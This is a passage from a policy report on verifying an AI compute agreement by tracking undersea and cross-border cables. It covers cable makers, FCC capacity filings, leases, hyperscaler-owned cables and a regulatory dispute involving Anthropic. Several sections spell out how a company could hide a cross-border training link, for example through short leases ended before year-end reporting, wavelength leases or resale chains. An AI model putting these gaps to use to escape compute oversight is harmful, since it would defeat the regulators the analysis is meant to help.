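Ship tracking showed only that a cable ship had spent weeks in an unusual place. The insiders revealed the customer, the price and the purpose, and a verifier investigating an AI link would probably need insiders too. People know about this case because the secrecy failed. Reuters reported that SubCom lays other cables for the US military, and outsiders can't say how many of those have gone unnoticed.

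### Why a long cable is hard to hide

Four companies make and install the great majority of undersea cable systems: SubCom of the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France, NEC of Japan and HMN Tech of China. A long cable needs repeaters and power equipment that few others can build, so keeping an ocean cable secret would almost certainly depend on one of the four not disclosing it. An agreement on AI could require them to report their orders. If only the United States and China were parties, the requirement would cover SubCom and HMN Tech, but a buyer could still order from Alcatel Submarine Networks or NEC.

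Ships are the next bottleneck. TeleGeography counts 62 installation and repair vessels worldwide. Recorded Future (2025), a security intelligence company, gives about 80, citing SubTel Forum's industry report, and five companies own more than half of them. Either number is small enough for a verifier to watch every ship, and SubTel Forum's online map already includes more than 50. The US Navy had to hire SubCom for its Diego Garcia cable because the Navy's only cable ship was 40 years old and could only do repairs.

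Large ships broadcast their identity and position through a transponder system called AIS. A crew can switch it off, as TeleGeography warns, and smugglers often do. But a ship laying 150 km of cable a day needs 40 days to cross the Atlantic, and turning AIS off for that long is suspicious in itself. Satellite images can show some of the ship's movements while AIS is off. A verifier would want to compare each ship's track with the published route of its announced job, since the *Dependable* was exposed by a stop that the announced cable route didn't explain.

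Before a cable is laid, a survey ship has to map the seabed along the whole route so that engineers can avoid steep slopes, fault zones and fishing grounds. Its slow passes over empty ocean are conspicuous. Qiu describes how the maritime data company Windward identified a Chinese research vessel loitering over a Pacific cable, and the same kind of tracking would pick up a ship surveying for a new one. The authorities' warnings to other ships can later confirm when and where the cable was laid.

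### Short cables without repeaters

Much of this evidence thins out for a cable short enough to need no repeaters.

| Evidence | Long cable with repeaters | Short cable without repeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Usually one of four companies | Many factories that make fiber or power cable |
| Ship | One of about 60 to 80 specialized vessels | A small cable ship or a barge |
| Time at sea | Weeks or months | Days |
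| Survey | A distinctive line across an ocean | Easily mistaken for other coastal work |

The network studies also do worse on small and regional cables, which made up most of the cables that *Nautilus* failed to match. A link might not need a telecoms cable at all. Undersea power cables often contain optical fibers for monitoring, and an owner could use the spare fibers to carry data. TeleGeography's count would not include a cable that officially carries only power.

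Charts are the best remaining source for a short cable, because its owner has a strong reason to want it shown. Fishing gear and anchors cause about two-thirds of cable faults, and 43 percent of faults happen in territorial waters. An owner who kept a cable across a busy strait off the charts would have to bury it deeply, and if a trawler still hooked it, a repair ship would have to come to the spot.

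## Who owns and who uses the capacity

A cable's location and ownership do not identify the companies that send data over it, because most owners sell or lease part of their capacity and the buyers often resell it. A company that wants to link two sites for AI training could be several contracts removed from anyone named in a landing license. A verifier therefore needs to know how companies divide a cable's capacity and which of their deals appear in public records.

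### How companies divide a cable

The owners of a consortium cable sign a contract, usually called the construction and maintenance agreement. It sets each owner's share of the cost, capacity and votes, which company will run each landing station, and how the owners will split repair costs. A committee of owners makes joint decisions.

On many older cables, each owner held a share of the total capacity in proportion to what it had paid, and the owners' committee decided when to install better equipment, so perhaps a dozen companies had to know about an upgrade and help pay for it. On most newer consortium cables, each owner takes whole fiber pairs, buys its own SLTE and decides when to light them. The partners still share the cable and its repairs, but they don't need to know how much capacity each has lit. A verifier interviewing people in the industry would therefore find fewer witnesses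 to an upgrade on a new cable than on an old one.

An owner can pass on part of its share through an indefeasible right of use (IRU). The FCC's *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026) defines an IRU as an agreement in which the holder pays up front for the whole term, such as 5, 10 or 20 years or the rest of the asset's useful life. A company with an IRU on an unlit fiber pair can choose its equipment and resell capacity as an owner can, but it normally has no vote in the consortium.

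A lease usually runs for a shorter time, with regular payments. In the most common kind, the seller runs the SLTE and gives the customer a wavelength that it connects to at a data center. The customer has no direct access to the undersea system and may not know which fiber pair carries its data.

Shared spectrum is a portion of a fiber pair's capacity, larger than a single wavelength but smaller than the whole pair. The pair carries a band of light frequencies, and its owner can give a customer part of that band, such as a quarter, to fill with the customer's own wavelengths. A quarter of a pair that can carry 20 terabits per second is 5 terabits per second, three times what two sites need to train a trillion-parameter model with an exchange at every step. The customer installs its own submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), often in a data center of its choice.

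Owners also swap capacity. A company with two fiber pairs on one Atlantic cable might trade one of them for a pair on a cable that lands elsewhere, so that a single break cannot cut it off. Companies usually write a swap as two IRUs, with little or no cash changing hands, so an investigator who looked only at payments could miss a backup route that two pooled sites got this way.

### The Trans-Pacific Express

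The Trans-Pacific Express (TPE), a consortium cable, has connected the United States with China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan since 2008. Telephone companies from all five places own it, including Verizon, China Telecom and South Korea's KT. It is one of very few direct cables between the United States and China, so it would interest anyone verifying an agreement between the two.

| Layer | Where the information is | What the public can see |
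|---|---|---|
| Countries where the cable lands | License file and FCC tables | All of them |
| Owners and their shares | License file | All of them |
| Total capacity | FCC tables | 6.7 terabits per second at the end of 2022 |
| How the owners divide the capacity | Consortium contract; each owner's report to the FCC | Nothing |
| IRUs and leases that the owners have granted | Contracts; net amounts in reports to the FCC | Totals for the whole Pacific |
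| Resale to further customers | Contracts between resellers and customers | Nothing |
| Where a customer's traffic starts and ends on land | The customer's own network records | Nothing |

Public records mostly show who owns a cable, not who uses it. The FCC made the same distinction in a 2023 statement to the White House budget office, *47 CFR 43.82, Annual International Circuit Capacity Reports*. It says licensing tells the agency who owns a cable, but only the annual capacity reports show how companies divide the capacity, including through indefeasible rights of use (IRUs) and leases.

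TPE's total capacity is large enough that the cable could support pooling. Training a trillion-parameter model would use about a quarter of it with an exchange at every step, or 1 percent with an exchange every 24 steps. The total does not show whether anyone has that much capacity to spare. TPE was the only Pacific cable with a public total for the end of 2022.

### What the FCC publishes each year

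Any company with a license for a cable between the United States and a foreign country must report capacity to the FCC by March 31 each year. Common carriers, which sell telecoms service to the public, must do the same if they have capacity on such a cable. The FCC first used the data mainly to study markets and review mergers, and now also uses it for national security and for restoring service after disasters such as hurricanes.

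Like India's telecoms regulator, Singapore's IMDA publishes national totals in its *Statistics on capacity/bandwidth services*. Singapore's companies owned about 352 terabits per second of international capacity in June 2024 and about 306 six months later. That drop is far larger than most training links would need.

Until recently, the licensees of each American cable filed an operator report, which gave the cable's total capacity and the total planned for two years later. Each company with capacity also filed a holder report with the following items for every cable:

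- capacity it owned
- IRUs it had acquired, minus IRUs it had granted
- leases it had taken, minus leases it had granted
- the sum of these, called net capacity held
- how much of that sum was activated and how much was not

The FCC's *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables* covers 64 cables and 104 companies. The companies' names are public even where their figures are not. The four hyperscalers file through subsidiaries, some of whose names don't identify the parent, such as GU Holdings for Google, Edge Cable Holdings for Meta and AMCS for Amazon. The list includes none of the leading companies that mainly develop AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that leases capacity for its own use is normally neither a licensee nor a common carrier, so it doesn't have to file.

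| Region | Cables listed | Cables with a public figure | Available capacity (terabits per second) | Net capacity held | Activated | Activated share of capacity held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 28 | 6 | 3,296 | 3,027 | 160 | 5.3% |
| Atlantic | 12 | 0 | 1,271 | 1,015 | 338 | 33.3% |
| Pacific | 24 | 1 | 708 | 634 | 283 | 44.7% |
| Total | 64 | 7 | 5,274 | 4,676 | 781 | 16.7% |

The seven cables with public figures have less than 2 percent of the total capacity, nearly all of it on AMX1, which connects Florida with Brazil and several other countries. The figure for one of the seven, a small cable between Puerto Rico and Sint Maarten, is zero. The operators of all the transatlantic cables, which would carry the traffic of an AI training pool spanning American and European sites, asked the FCC to withhold their figures.

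Regional totals include the confidential figures, so outsiders can sometimes estimate the figure for a single cable. Atlantic capacity rose by about 402 terabits per second during 2022, and Google's Grace Hopper cable, which lands in Britain and Spain, first appears in that year's column. The cable probably accounts for much of the increase. This method works only for a large new cable in a year with little other growth, and it does not show who uses the capacity.

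Activated capacity includes capacity that companies sell to customers or use themselves, capacity they reserve for emergencies, and idle capacity they could use immediately. Traffic could therefore grow a good deal without changing the reported figure, for example if a company started a training run over a wavelength that its carrier had lit years before.

When one filer grants an IRU to another, the first subtracts it and the second adds it, so the two entries cancel out in the regional total. Yet the net totals are negative in every region. Across all cables, filers owned 5,113 terabits per second but held 4,676 after IRUs and leases. The missing 437 terabits per second, or 8.5 percent, must mostly have gone to companies that do not report to the FCC, such as foreign carriers and private users, although filing errors could explain some of the difference. The FCC does not draw this inference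 itself. On the Atlantic, the missing share is 20 percent, or about 256 terabits per second, which is enough for 160 pools of the trillion-parameter size with an exchange at every step.

The FCC could also check the two reports against each other. For the end of 2022, the owned capacity in the holder reports was 96.9 percent of the available capacity in the operator reports, a gap of about 162 terabits per second. That is close enough for studying a market, but the gap is a hundred times the capacity of the link in the trillion-parameter example.

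### How the figures became confidential

The FCC's trend table, which starts in 2007, gives a capacity figure for every cable in service from 2010, when there were 41, through 2014. Operators withheld the figures for about half the cables for 2015 and for a growing share in later years. The public therefore knows more about the capacity of the cables that existed in 2010 than about the far larger ones built since.

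A company gets confidential treatment by ticking a box on the registration form. One of its officers certifies that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and the company has to explain why only if someone asks for the data. As of the 2023 statement, the FCC had set no time limit on this protection.

Companies seem to keep some capacity figures confidential out of habit. The figure for MAREA, which Microsoft, Meta and the Spanish company Telxius built between Virginia and Spain, is public for 2021 (178 terabits per second) and confidential for every other year. Two older Atlantic cables, AC-1 and Yellow, have public figures for 2020 but not for the years just before or after. TPE's figure for 2019 is confidential, but the public figures on either side of it are identical, at 6.61 terabits per second. A company protecting a real trade secret would be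 unlikely to disclose it for a single year, so a forgotten checkbox is a more likely explanation.

An easy test would be to ask the FCC for withheld figures, which anyone can do. The company then has to justify keeping them confidential. A 2019 Supreme Court decision made it easier for federal agencies to withhold commercial information, so requests for current data would probably fail. A company might find it harder to justify withholding a figure from 2015, especially if it had accidentally published a later one. But old totals would mostly help a verifier understand the market, and an investigation would need the names of capacity holders.

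The published figures also need care because the definition of capacity changed at the end of 2018, when the FCC clarified that available capacity means everything a cable could carry, lit and unlit. The total for all cables then rose from 412 terabits per second for 2017 to 3,058 for 2019, although the number of cables in service grew only from 47 to 53. The Taino-Carib cable, a short link between Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, went from 120 gigabits per second to 40,400 in one year. Much of this growth came from the new definition. The change may also help explain why the activated share in the Americas is only 5 percent, since overstating the total lowers the lit share.

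The FCC is also slow to publish capacity data. When it announced its new cable rules in August 2025, it was still citing totals from the end of 2022. It released the data for the end of 2024, which listed 102 filers, on December 17, 2025, according to its *Annual Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026), another statement to the budget office. With a delay of almost a year, a company could finish a training run before the public saw even the regional totals for that period.

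Commercial publishers sometimes report capacity sooner than the FCC. Analysys Mason's *Total US submarine cable capacity was 7107Tbit/s in 2023* (2025) puts the national total about a third above the FCC's figure for 2022 and forecasts growth of at least 59 percent by the end of 2028. Like the FCC's totals, this figure does not show who uses the capacity. The FCC told the budget office in 2023 that neither it nor the Department of Homeland Security had found another source of data on capacity holders. The paid TeleGeography data that Wang and colleagues used may be such a source, because it covers leased capacity. But no company officer certifies the commercial data, whereas a false report to the FCC can lead to prosecution.

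### The new capacity report

The FCC rewrote the capacity reports in its August 2025 order. According to the order's Federal Register summary, *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), the agency abolished the operator report because co-owners of a cable, who often compete, had to show each other sensitive figures to fill it in. The holder report, which each company files alone, now has to cover everything.

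The change removes the cross-check between the two reports. The FCC expects clearer definitions to let it add up the owned capacity in the holder reports instead. It now defines available capacity by the equipment currently on the cable, and design capacity as the most the fibers could ever carry. The new definitions are an improvement, although they will make new figures hard to compare with old ones. The public could also lose some of the little information it has, such as TPE's total. A cable's total will now come from several owners' reports, so the FCC might have to withhold it if even one owner ticks the box to request confidentiality.

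Other changes add information that the FCC has never collected every year:

- Companies must state whether they have sold, bought or leased a fiber pair or spectrum. For each deal they must give the cable, the landing points in the United States and abroad, and the company that manages the pair or spectrum if it is not the owner.
- Licensees and carriers must state whether they own or control SLTE at the American end, the foreign end, or both.
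- They must report capacity on domestic cables, such as those to Hawaii and Guam. Traffic from Asia can come ashore on an island and continue to the mainland on a domestic cable, and until now the FCC could not see who held capacity on that second leg.

The FCC may now also share confidential reports directly with Team Telecom, the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department. Previously it shared them only after a public notice that gave companies a chance to object. It issued such notices every year from 2019 and no company objected, so the change mainly saves time. The agencies must keep the data confidential, and the FCC must still tell companies when it shares their reports.

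The rules took effect in stages. In a February 2026 notice, the FCC told companies to file only the old items that spring (*Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers*, 2026). It received the budget office's approval for the rest on June 26.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| End of the operator report | In force since November 26, 2025 |
| Fiber-pair and spectrum deals, SLTE control, domestic cables, new definitions | In force since July 8, 2026; first due in reports by March 31, 2027 |
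| Direct sharing with security agencies | In force since July 8, 2026 |
| Capacity reports from SLTE owners that are neither licensees nor carriers | Adopted in June 2026; no start date as of the July 2026 notice |
| Yearly lists of IRUs and leases from applicants that skip Team Telecom review | Adopted in June 2026; no start date as of the July 2026 notice |

Applicants that skip the review must send their first list to both the FCC and Team Telecom within 60 days of starting service, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026).

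### How close the new fields come to a training link

Suppose an AI company has reached its compute cap in Oregon and wants to pool compute with a partner in Japan. It takes a 15-year indefeasible right of use (IRU) on a quarter of the spectrum on a carrier's fiber pair and installs its own submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) at both ends. Under the old rules, the carrier would have subtracted the capacity from its total for that cable, and its report would not have shown who held the capacity or where it led. Under the new rules, the carrier must report the spectrum deal on that cable, the landing points in Oregon and Japan, and the AI company as manager. Once the rules for SLTE owners take effect, the AI company will also have to file a capacity report.

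One yearly file would then give an American official a company's name, a cable and a landing point on each side of the ocean. No other public or official record of undersea cables combines these details for a company that owns no part of the cable. The landing points are especially useful on branching systems such as TPE. Its license file shows that the cable reaches four foreign places, and the new report would show which of them a particular fiber pair connects to.

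The new fields address Team Telecom's warning about foreign companies that run their own SLTE without a license. Industry groups objected that reporting SLTE would add work without demonstrably improving security. The extra work looks modest, since the FCC expects 133 companies to file and estimates that each report will take about 20 hours.

The public would see almost none of this information. Companies can still tick the box to request confidential treatment, and the FCC has promised to release only aggregated data. Its tables for the end of 2022 gave holders' capacity by region, not by company and cable. A similar summary of the new fields might report the number of spectrum deals in the Pacific. As with SLTE addresses, a treaty partner such as China would depend on what the American agencies chose to share.

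Even the agencies would miss some links. If the AI company leased an ordinary 400-gigabit wavelength instead of spectrum, the carrier would not have to list the deal separately. The wavelength would add only a little to one total for activated capacity, but could carry six times the traffic of the trillion-parameter example with an exchange every 24 steps. A company that wanted to stay out of the report would choose the wavelength, which is also cheaper.

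Companies report the capacity they hold on December 31, so the reports can also miss capacity leased for only part of the year. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design assumed a training run of 100 days. A company could take a short lease in February, finish training in June and end the lease before anyone had to report it. IRUs are too long and expensive to use this way.

Resale can hide the user as well. If a carrier grants an IRU on a fiber pair to a foreign company that manages it and sells spectrum to others, the carrier would report the foreign company as manager, and the final customer might not be reported at all. INCOMPAS raised a similar uncertainty about the blanket license for SLTE owners. It asked the FCC whether the license covers a company that takes an IRU but hires another firm to own and run the SLTE, and whether the duties begin when a company signs the IRU or when its equipment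 enters commercial service. If they begin with commercial service, a training run that its owner described as a test might not trigger them.

Contracts could close part of this gap, since each seller in a chain knows its own customer. According to INCOMPAS, some cable owners already reserve the right to audit customers or cut off service if they break sanctions or export-control laws. An agreement on AI could require a similar clause against pooling. INCOMPAS warns that such clauses do little to prevent a breach. Sellers would also have to ask for sensitive information from customers who may be their competitors. But a seller that could lose its license over a customer's training run would have a reason to ask where the traffic starts and ends on land, a question not included in the FCC's capacity report.

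## Cables owned by a single technology company

A verifier can ask a seller of cable capacity about its customers, but a cable that a company builds for its own data centers may have no seller or customers. Google and Meta already run such cables, and Amazon plans to. Microsoft mostly shares ownership of its cables with others.

### From buying capacity to owning cables

In the 2000s the hyperscalers rented capacity from telephone companies. Google joined its first consortium for Unity, a cable between the United States and Japan that opened in 2010. Microsoft was still buying capacity on other firms' Atlantic cables in 2015. By then the hyperscalers had also begun to lead projects, and Microsoft and Meta shared MAREA with only one telecoms company, Telxius. Google then paid for all of Curie, an intercontinental cable between California and Chile that the FCC licensed in 2019. Amazon was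 the last of the builders to pay for a cable alone. Its Atlantic cable Fastnet is the first it will build without partners, after consortium projects such as Bifrost, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS to build Fastnet subsea internet cable* (2025).

In 2016, internet backbone providers, the carriers that link other networks together, still accounted for most of the demand for international bandwidth, according to TeleGeography figures cited by the FCC. By 2020, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for two-thirds of the international capacity in use. At that volume, it makes sense for a company to own whole fiber pairs. An owner also chooses the route and the opening date, and can upgrade the submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) without anyone else's approval.

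Licenses follow the same trend. The FCC's *Cable Landing Licenses Granted since 2016*, which runs to January 2025, lists 27 new cables between the United States and another country. A hyperscaler's subsidiary is the lead applicant for 5 of the 12 licensed before 2020 and for 9 of the 15 licensed since.

The list gives each cable's route, applicant and grant date, but not its fiber pairs or capacity. Those figures in the table come mostly from the owners' announcements.

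| Cable | Owners | Route | Fiber pairs | Design capacity (terabits per second) | US license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | Google | California–Chile | 4 | 72 | Granted September 2019 |
| Dunant | Google | Virginia–France | 12 | 250 | Granted March 2020 |
| Grace Hopper | Google | New York–Britain and Spain | 16 | About 350 | Granted January 2022 |
| Firmina | Google | United States–Brazil, Uruguay, Argentina | 12 | About 240 | Granted December 2022 |
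| Sol | Google | Florida–Bermuda, Azores, Spain | 16 | Unknown | Applied September 2025 |
| Anjana | Meta | South Carolina–Spain | 24 | 480 | Applied April 2023, pending in May 2026 |
| Waterworth | Meta | United States, Brazil, South Africa, India and others | 24 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Petal | Meta | United States–France | Unknown | 1,000 | Unknown |
| Fastnet | Amazon | Maryland–Ireland | Unknown | More than 320 | Unknown |
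| Sta'O'Nuk | Amazon | Washington state–Japan | 20 | 420 | Unknown |
| MAREA | Microsoft, Meta, Telxius | Virginia–Spain | 8 | 200 | Granted May 2017 |
| New Cross-Pacific | Microsoft and Asian carriers | Oregon–China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 7 | About 80 | Granted January 2017 |
| Amitié | Meta, Microsoft and others | Massachusetts–Britain and France | 16 | Up to 400 | Granted April 2021 |
| Echo | Google, Meta | California–Guam, Singapore, Indonesia | 12 | 144 | Granted January 2022 |
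| Apricot | Google, Meta, PLDT and others | Guam–Japan, Taiwan, Philippines, Indonesia, Singapore | 12 | 190 | Granted January 2025 |
| Bifrost | Meta, Amazon, Keppel, Telkom Indonesia | US West Coast–Guam, Mexico, Southeast Asia | 12 | About 260 | Granted January 2025 |

Fastnet would add an Atlantic cable to Amazon's network in 2028. If its fiber pairs carry 20 terabits per second each, it has about 16 of them. Waterworth, which Meta announced in February 2025, is more than 50,000 km long, far longer than any other cable in the table. The FCC application for its US landings will put on record even the segments that never approach the United States. Microsoft has a share in New Cross-Pacific, one of the few direct links between the United States and China.

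### What the companies say about AI

In its press release for Fastnet, Amazon promises "fast and reliable cloud and AI services across the Atlantic" (AWS (2025)). The Maryland Department of Commerce likewise says the cable will help meet demand for AI and cloud computing. However, a permit application for the cable gives its purpose as telecommunications connectivity and keeping Europe competitive, according to *Ocean City to Ireland*, a report by the Maryland television station WBOC. Meta presented Waterworth as infrastructure for AI, and the FCC gave AI as a reason to speed up cable building in general.

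None of these statements distinguishes between serving distant users and training models, and most of the public explanations fit serving users better. Analysys Mason's *Submarine cables are fundamental to maintaining US tech leadership* (2026) describes the cables as a way for American data centers to serve customers around the world, including with AI.

*The Impact of AI on Submarine Cable Networks* (Carlson, 2025) lists distributed training among the possible sources of demand for long-distance bandwidth, along with shifting work between places and times, and legal constraints such as export controls and data sovereignty. It summarizes a webinar by TeleGeography and Ciena, which sells submarine line terminal equipment and would profit from the demand. It does not estimate how much traffic any of these sources would create.

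A cable's capacity is weak evidence of what it carries. By a rough calculation, an AI service that sent a billion tokens per second across the Atlantic, at four bytes per token, would need about 32 gigabits per second, or one ten-thousandth of Fastnet's 320 terabits per second. Training a trillion-parameter model with an exchange at every step would take 1.6 terabits per second each way, or half a percent of Fastnet's capacity. Neither use explains a cable of that size, but ordinary growth in internet bandwidth can. International bandwidth grew 24 percent a year for four years to reach 1,835 terabits per second in 2025, and at that rate it increases by more than Fastnet's capacity each year.

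Copying data sets could also produce more traffic than training. Carlson mentions that Meta's training data is measured in exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Moving one exabyte in ten days takes about 9.3 terabits per second, almost six times the rate of the every-step exchange. The imaginary text service, at 32 gigabits per second, would use about as much capacity as a low-communication training run. A verifier who knew only the volume of traffic could mistake one for the other, although text for users flows mostly one way and training updates flow equally in both directions.

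### Are private cables easier or harder to watch?

A private cable should be easier to verify in some ways because it has one named owner, who usually announces it and needs a license to land it, and there are often known computing sites at both ends. But verification should also be harder because there are no partners or customers to act as witnesses, the traffic stays inside one company, and the owner can light capacity without signing a contract. These advantages and disadvantages apply at different stages in the life of a cable.

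During construction, a private cable is at least as visible as a shared one. Amazon announced Fastnet about three years before its planned opening, and local paperwork adds details that the press release lacks. According to S&P Global (2026), a landing station of about 24,000 square feet is planned beside the airport in Ocean City, Maryland, for the third quarter of 2027, with Amazon as an expected tenant. In Ireland, Amazon has applied to build its own station near Clonakilty, with a substation and generators. The Maryland station could draw up to 5 megawatts, which is normal for a station that hosts several companies' equipment. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, that could also power about 4,000 AI chips, so an inspector would want to look inside.

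The computing sites are just as easy to identify. Converge Digest's *AWS Unveils Fastnet Cable Linking Maryland and Ireland* names the two groups of Amazon data centers that the cable will join, in Northern Virginia and Ireland. It also mentions a branching unit that would let Amazon add landing points later. Because a new branch would need only a short cable, a verifier would have to keep checking after the main cable opened.

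License files are less helpful. The application for Sol, on which the FCC (2026) sought comment in February 2026, comes from Starfish Infrastructure, and Google appears only in the ownership section. A verifier who checked only granted licenses would also miss Anjana, a working cable with more fiber pairs than any licensed one in the table. Meta applied for Anjana's license in April 2023, and a notice from the FCC (2026) shows the application still pending three years later. The cable operates on temporary permission, which depends on a provisional security agreement that Meta's subsidiary made with Team Telecom in December 2025. Anyone can read the agreement in the FCC's database.

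Pending applications fill most of that gap and appear early. Meta filed its application for a cable called ORCA in December 2024, and Team Telecom later extended its first review to January 2026 (FCC, 2025).

It is only slightly harder to learn from a cable's owners when fiber pairs are lit if the cable is private, because on most new consortium cables each owner already lights its own pairs without telling its partners. More evidence is missing from the FCC's new capacity report. A company that lights a pair for its own use makes no deal, so the field for fiber-pair and spectrum deals stays empty.

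A single owner makes the rest of the report easier to read, because one company's figures cover the whole cable if nobody else holds an indefeasible right of use (IRU) on it. The FCC would then know which company was behind any increase in activated capacity. The owner must also buy its submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) from a few suppliers, and an agreement could require those suppliers to report their sales.

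Outsiders have the least evidence about a private cable once it is in service. The same company sends and receives the data, so there is no invoice for the transfer and nobody outside the company has to know about it. The known data centers at each end narrow the search to particular buildings, but they are not suspicious in themselves, because nearly every hyperscaler cable connects such sites.

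Private cables have some outside users. The telephone company Orange helped Google land its Dunant cable in France and received fiber pairs in return. In Southeast Asia, local carriers such as PLDT and Telkom Indonesia are co-applicants with Google, Meta and Amazon in FCC filings. These companies know a good deal about how the cables are built and repaired, but very little about the traffic on a hyperscaler's own fiber pairs.

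A company that rents chips from Amazon in Virginia and Ireland could train one model across both while dealing with Amazon only as a cloud provider, not as a cable owner. Amazon would carry the model updates over its own network, and the only commercial record would be a cloud bill. That bill might be better evidence than anything in a cable registry, since it would list the customer, the two regions and the amount of data moved between them.

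### Anthropic and the coalition

Anthropic, which supported the licensing of SLTE owners, takes part in this market as a customer and relies on cables that others own. Its filing of January 22, 2026, as the FCC quotes it, is concerned with what a hostile owner of SLTE or fiber could do to AI traffic, and it describes several dangers:

- The owner could refuse service, degrade it or switch off equipment that AI work depends on.
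- It could slow or reroute traffic just enough to make a link useless for a demanding task, without cutting it off.
- It could attack the traffic actively, in ways that encryption alone cannot fully prevent.
- It could copy traffic that the customer had not encrypted.

Whoever runs a cable's submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) may have access to the decrypted traffic or the keys even when the link is encrypted. Operators often encrypt links between data centers at the optical connection, which protects the data only between the SLTE at one end and the SLTE at the other. Anthropic proposed extra requirements to address the risks from outside service providers.

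The International Connectivity Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Verizon, replied on May 27 in a letter to the FCC. It said that Anthropic's comments contained various technical errors and showed a misunderstanding of cable vulnerabilities and regulations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026). Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so the dispute divided companies that are otherwise close partners.

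In earlier comments on SLTE licensing, the coalition argued that third-party SLTE is physically and logically separate from the rest of the cable and "can only affect their own traffic" on the fiber pair. It concluded that a company with such equipment neither lands nor operates a cable, and therefore does not need a license under the 1921 act.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different risks. The coalition was describing the risk that one user's equipment poses to everyone else on the cable, which does appear to be small. Anthropic was describing the risk to a customer whose own data passes through that equipment. If Anthropic leased a wavelength from a reseller, the reseller's SLTE would handle Anthropic's traffic, and separating that SLTE from other fiber pairs would not protect the traffic. The coalition's argument is strong against the idea that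 a hostile customer could take over a whole cable, but it does not address the risk from resellers.

The FCC sided with Anthropic on the main question. Its draft order, published eight days after the coalition's letter, repeats Anthropic's list of dangers twice and finds that the owner of leased-out SLTE may still be able to see, control or stop the traffic. But the FCC agreed with the coalition that low-risk applicants should be able to skip the Team Telecom review, which would speed up licensing.

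The coalition, whose members care a great deal about speed, commissioned the Analysys Mason report. The report says that American companies abandoned all or part of three advanced projects after long waits and refusals, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. It also estimates that continuing delays could cost the US economy $151–301 billion between 2031 and 2035. This second estimate is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that delays would cut the growth of the digital economy by 5 to 10 percent.

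The exchange is useful to a verifier mainly because, if a hostile SLTE operator could watch a customer's traffic, a cooperative one could measure it for an inspector. Encryption between the data centers would hide the contents of the traffic but not its volume and timing, which are what an inspector would need.

### What an owner could offer a verifier

Hyperscalers already collect the necessary data for their own purposes. ITPro's *AWS targets cloud resilience and AI networking gains* reports that Amazon claims to have complete visibility of every link in its network. An owner could share some parts of that information much more easily than others.

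| What the owner shares | What it would show | What the owner would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Lit capacity of each cable | Large upgrades, once a year | How much capacity it has to spare |
| SLTE logs | When it lit or removed each wavelength | Equipment types, faults and network layout |
| Traffic on each fiber pair, by hour and direction | Large, steady flows that are equal both ways | Growth, product launches and backup plans |
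| Traffic between AI sites in different countries | Whether two sites exchange enough to train together | Its own research schedule and some customers' activity |

For the first item, an owner would only have to leave the confidentiality box on its FCC report unticked, as MAREA's operator once did.

Logs from submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) record when capacity became available, but they are weaker evidence of its use, because a wavelength sends a continuous stream of light whether or not it carries customer data. The routers behind the SLTE count the data that crosses the cable. A verifier would want both records, because the logs set an upper limit on the traffic the routers could have carried.

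Hourly traffic totals for a fiber pair could reveal a large training run that exchanges data at every step. The trillion-parameter example would add a steady, equal flow in each direction for months, whereas user traffic rises and falls with the time of day. But a low-communication run would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

Finding those runs would require the owner to report traffic between particular AI sites. To reveal less, the owner could certify only that no two registered sites in different countries exchanged more than an agreed amount. The limit of 25 gigabits per second in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be too high for this purpose. Even one gigabit per second would allow the trillion-parameter example an exchange about every 400 steps at 4 bits per number, which is within the range that the first DiLoCo experiments tested. A limit that low would also interfere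 with normal work such as copying data sets, so the owner would need a way to declare exceptions, and each exception would reveal something about its business to the verifier.

The owner of a private cable would be reporting on itself, using counters it controls at both ends. Inspectors could reduce that problem by reading the equipment directly, on dates the owner did not choose, and comparing what one end sent with what the other received. Each government could inspect its own end, so neither would have to admit the other's inspectors.

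Companies have resisted much smaller disclosures. INCOMPAS's *Reply Comments in FCC Submarine Cable Reform Proceeding* (2025) opposed rules that would have made cable companies name their service providers and customers. Under the FCC's filing system, a company that withholds information must file a public request for confidential treatment (FCC, 2026), so outsiders know that the information exists and who has it. An AI agreement could copy this partial compromise.

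The security rules could be a bigger obstacle to inspection than the companies' wish for privacy. The FCC's 2026 draft would forbid licensees to use outside service providers that can access a cable from a foreign adversary's territory. A Chinese official reading SLTE logs in Virginia would have the kind of access the rule is meant to prevent, even though an inspector is not a service provider. Under an agreement with China, the United States would have to write an exception or have its own officials read the logs and give China a summary.

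## Links that cross a land border

A company can avoid most of the rules on undersea cables if it can reach its partner by land. An American company at its compute cap could have a partner in Canada or Mexico, where fiber already crosses the border on bridges, beside railways and under rivers.

### Why pooling is easier over land

Land cables are not subject to the power limit on long undersea cables, because operators put amplifiers in roadside huts every 80 to 100 km and power them from the local grid. Manufacturers routinely sell land cables with 864 fibers, or 432 pairs. At the 51 terabits per second per pair that Epoch AI assumes for land, one such cable could carry about 22 petabits per second, more than three times what Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design needs.

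Technicians can drive to a broken cable or failed amplifier on land, so a repair usually takes hours instead of weeks. The distances can also be short enough that signal delay hardly matters.

Land crossings leave less evidence than submarine cables. They need no cable ship, seabed survey or landing station, and the new cable may share a duct with other carriers' cables. Governments usually give a carrier one general authorization that covers its whole network, including crossings it builds later. The detailed permits come from whoever controls the bridge, road or riverbank, so a verifier would have to collect them from many local offices.

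### The United States, Canada and Mexico

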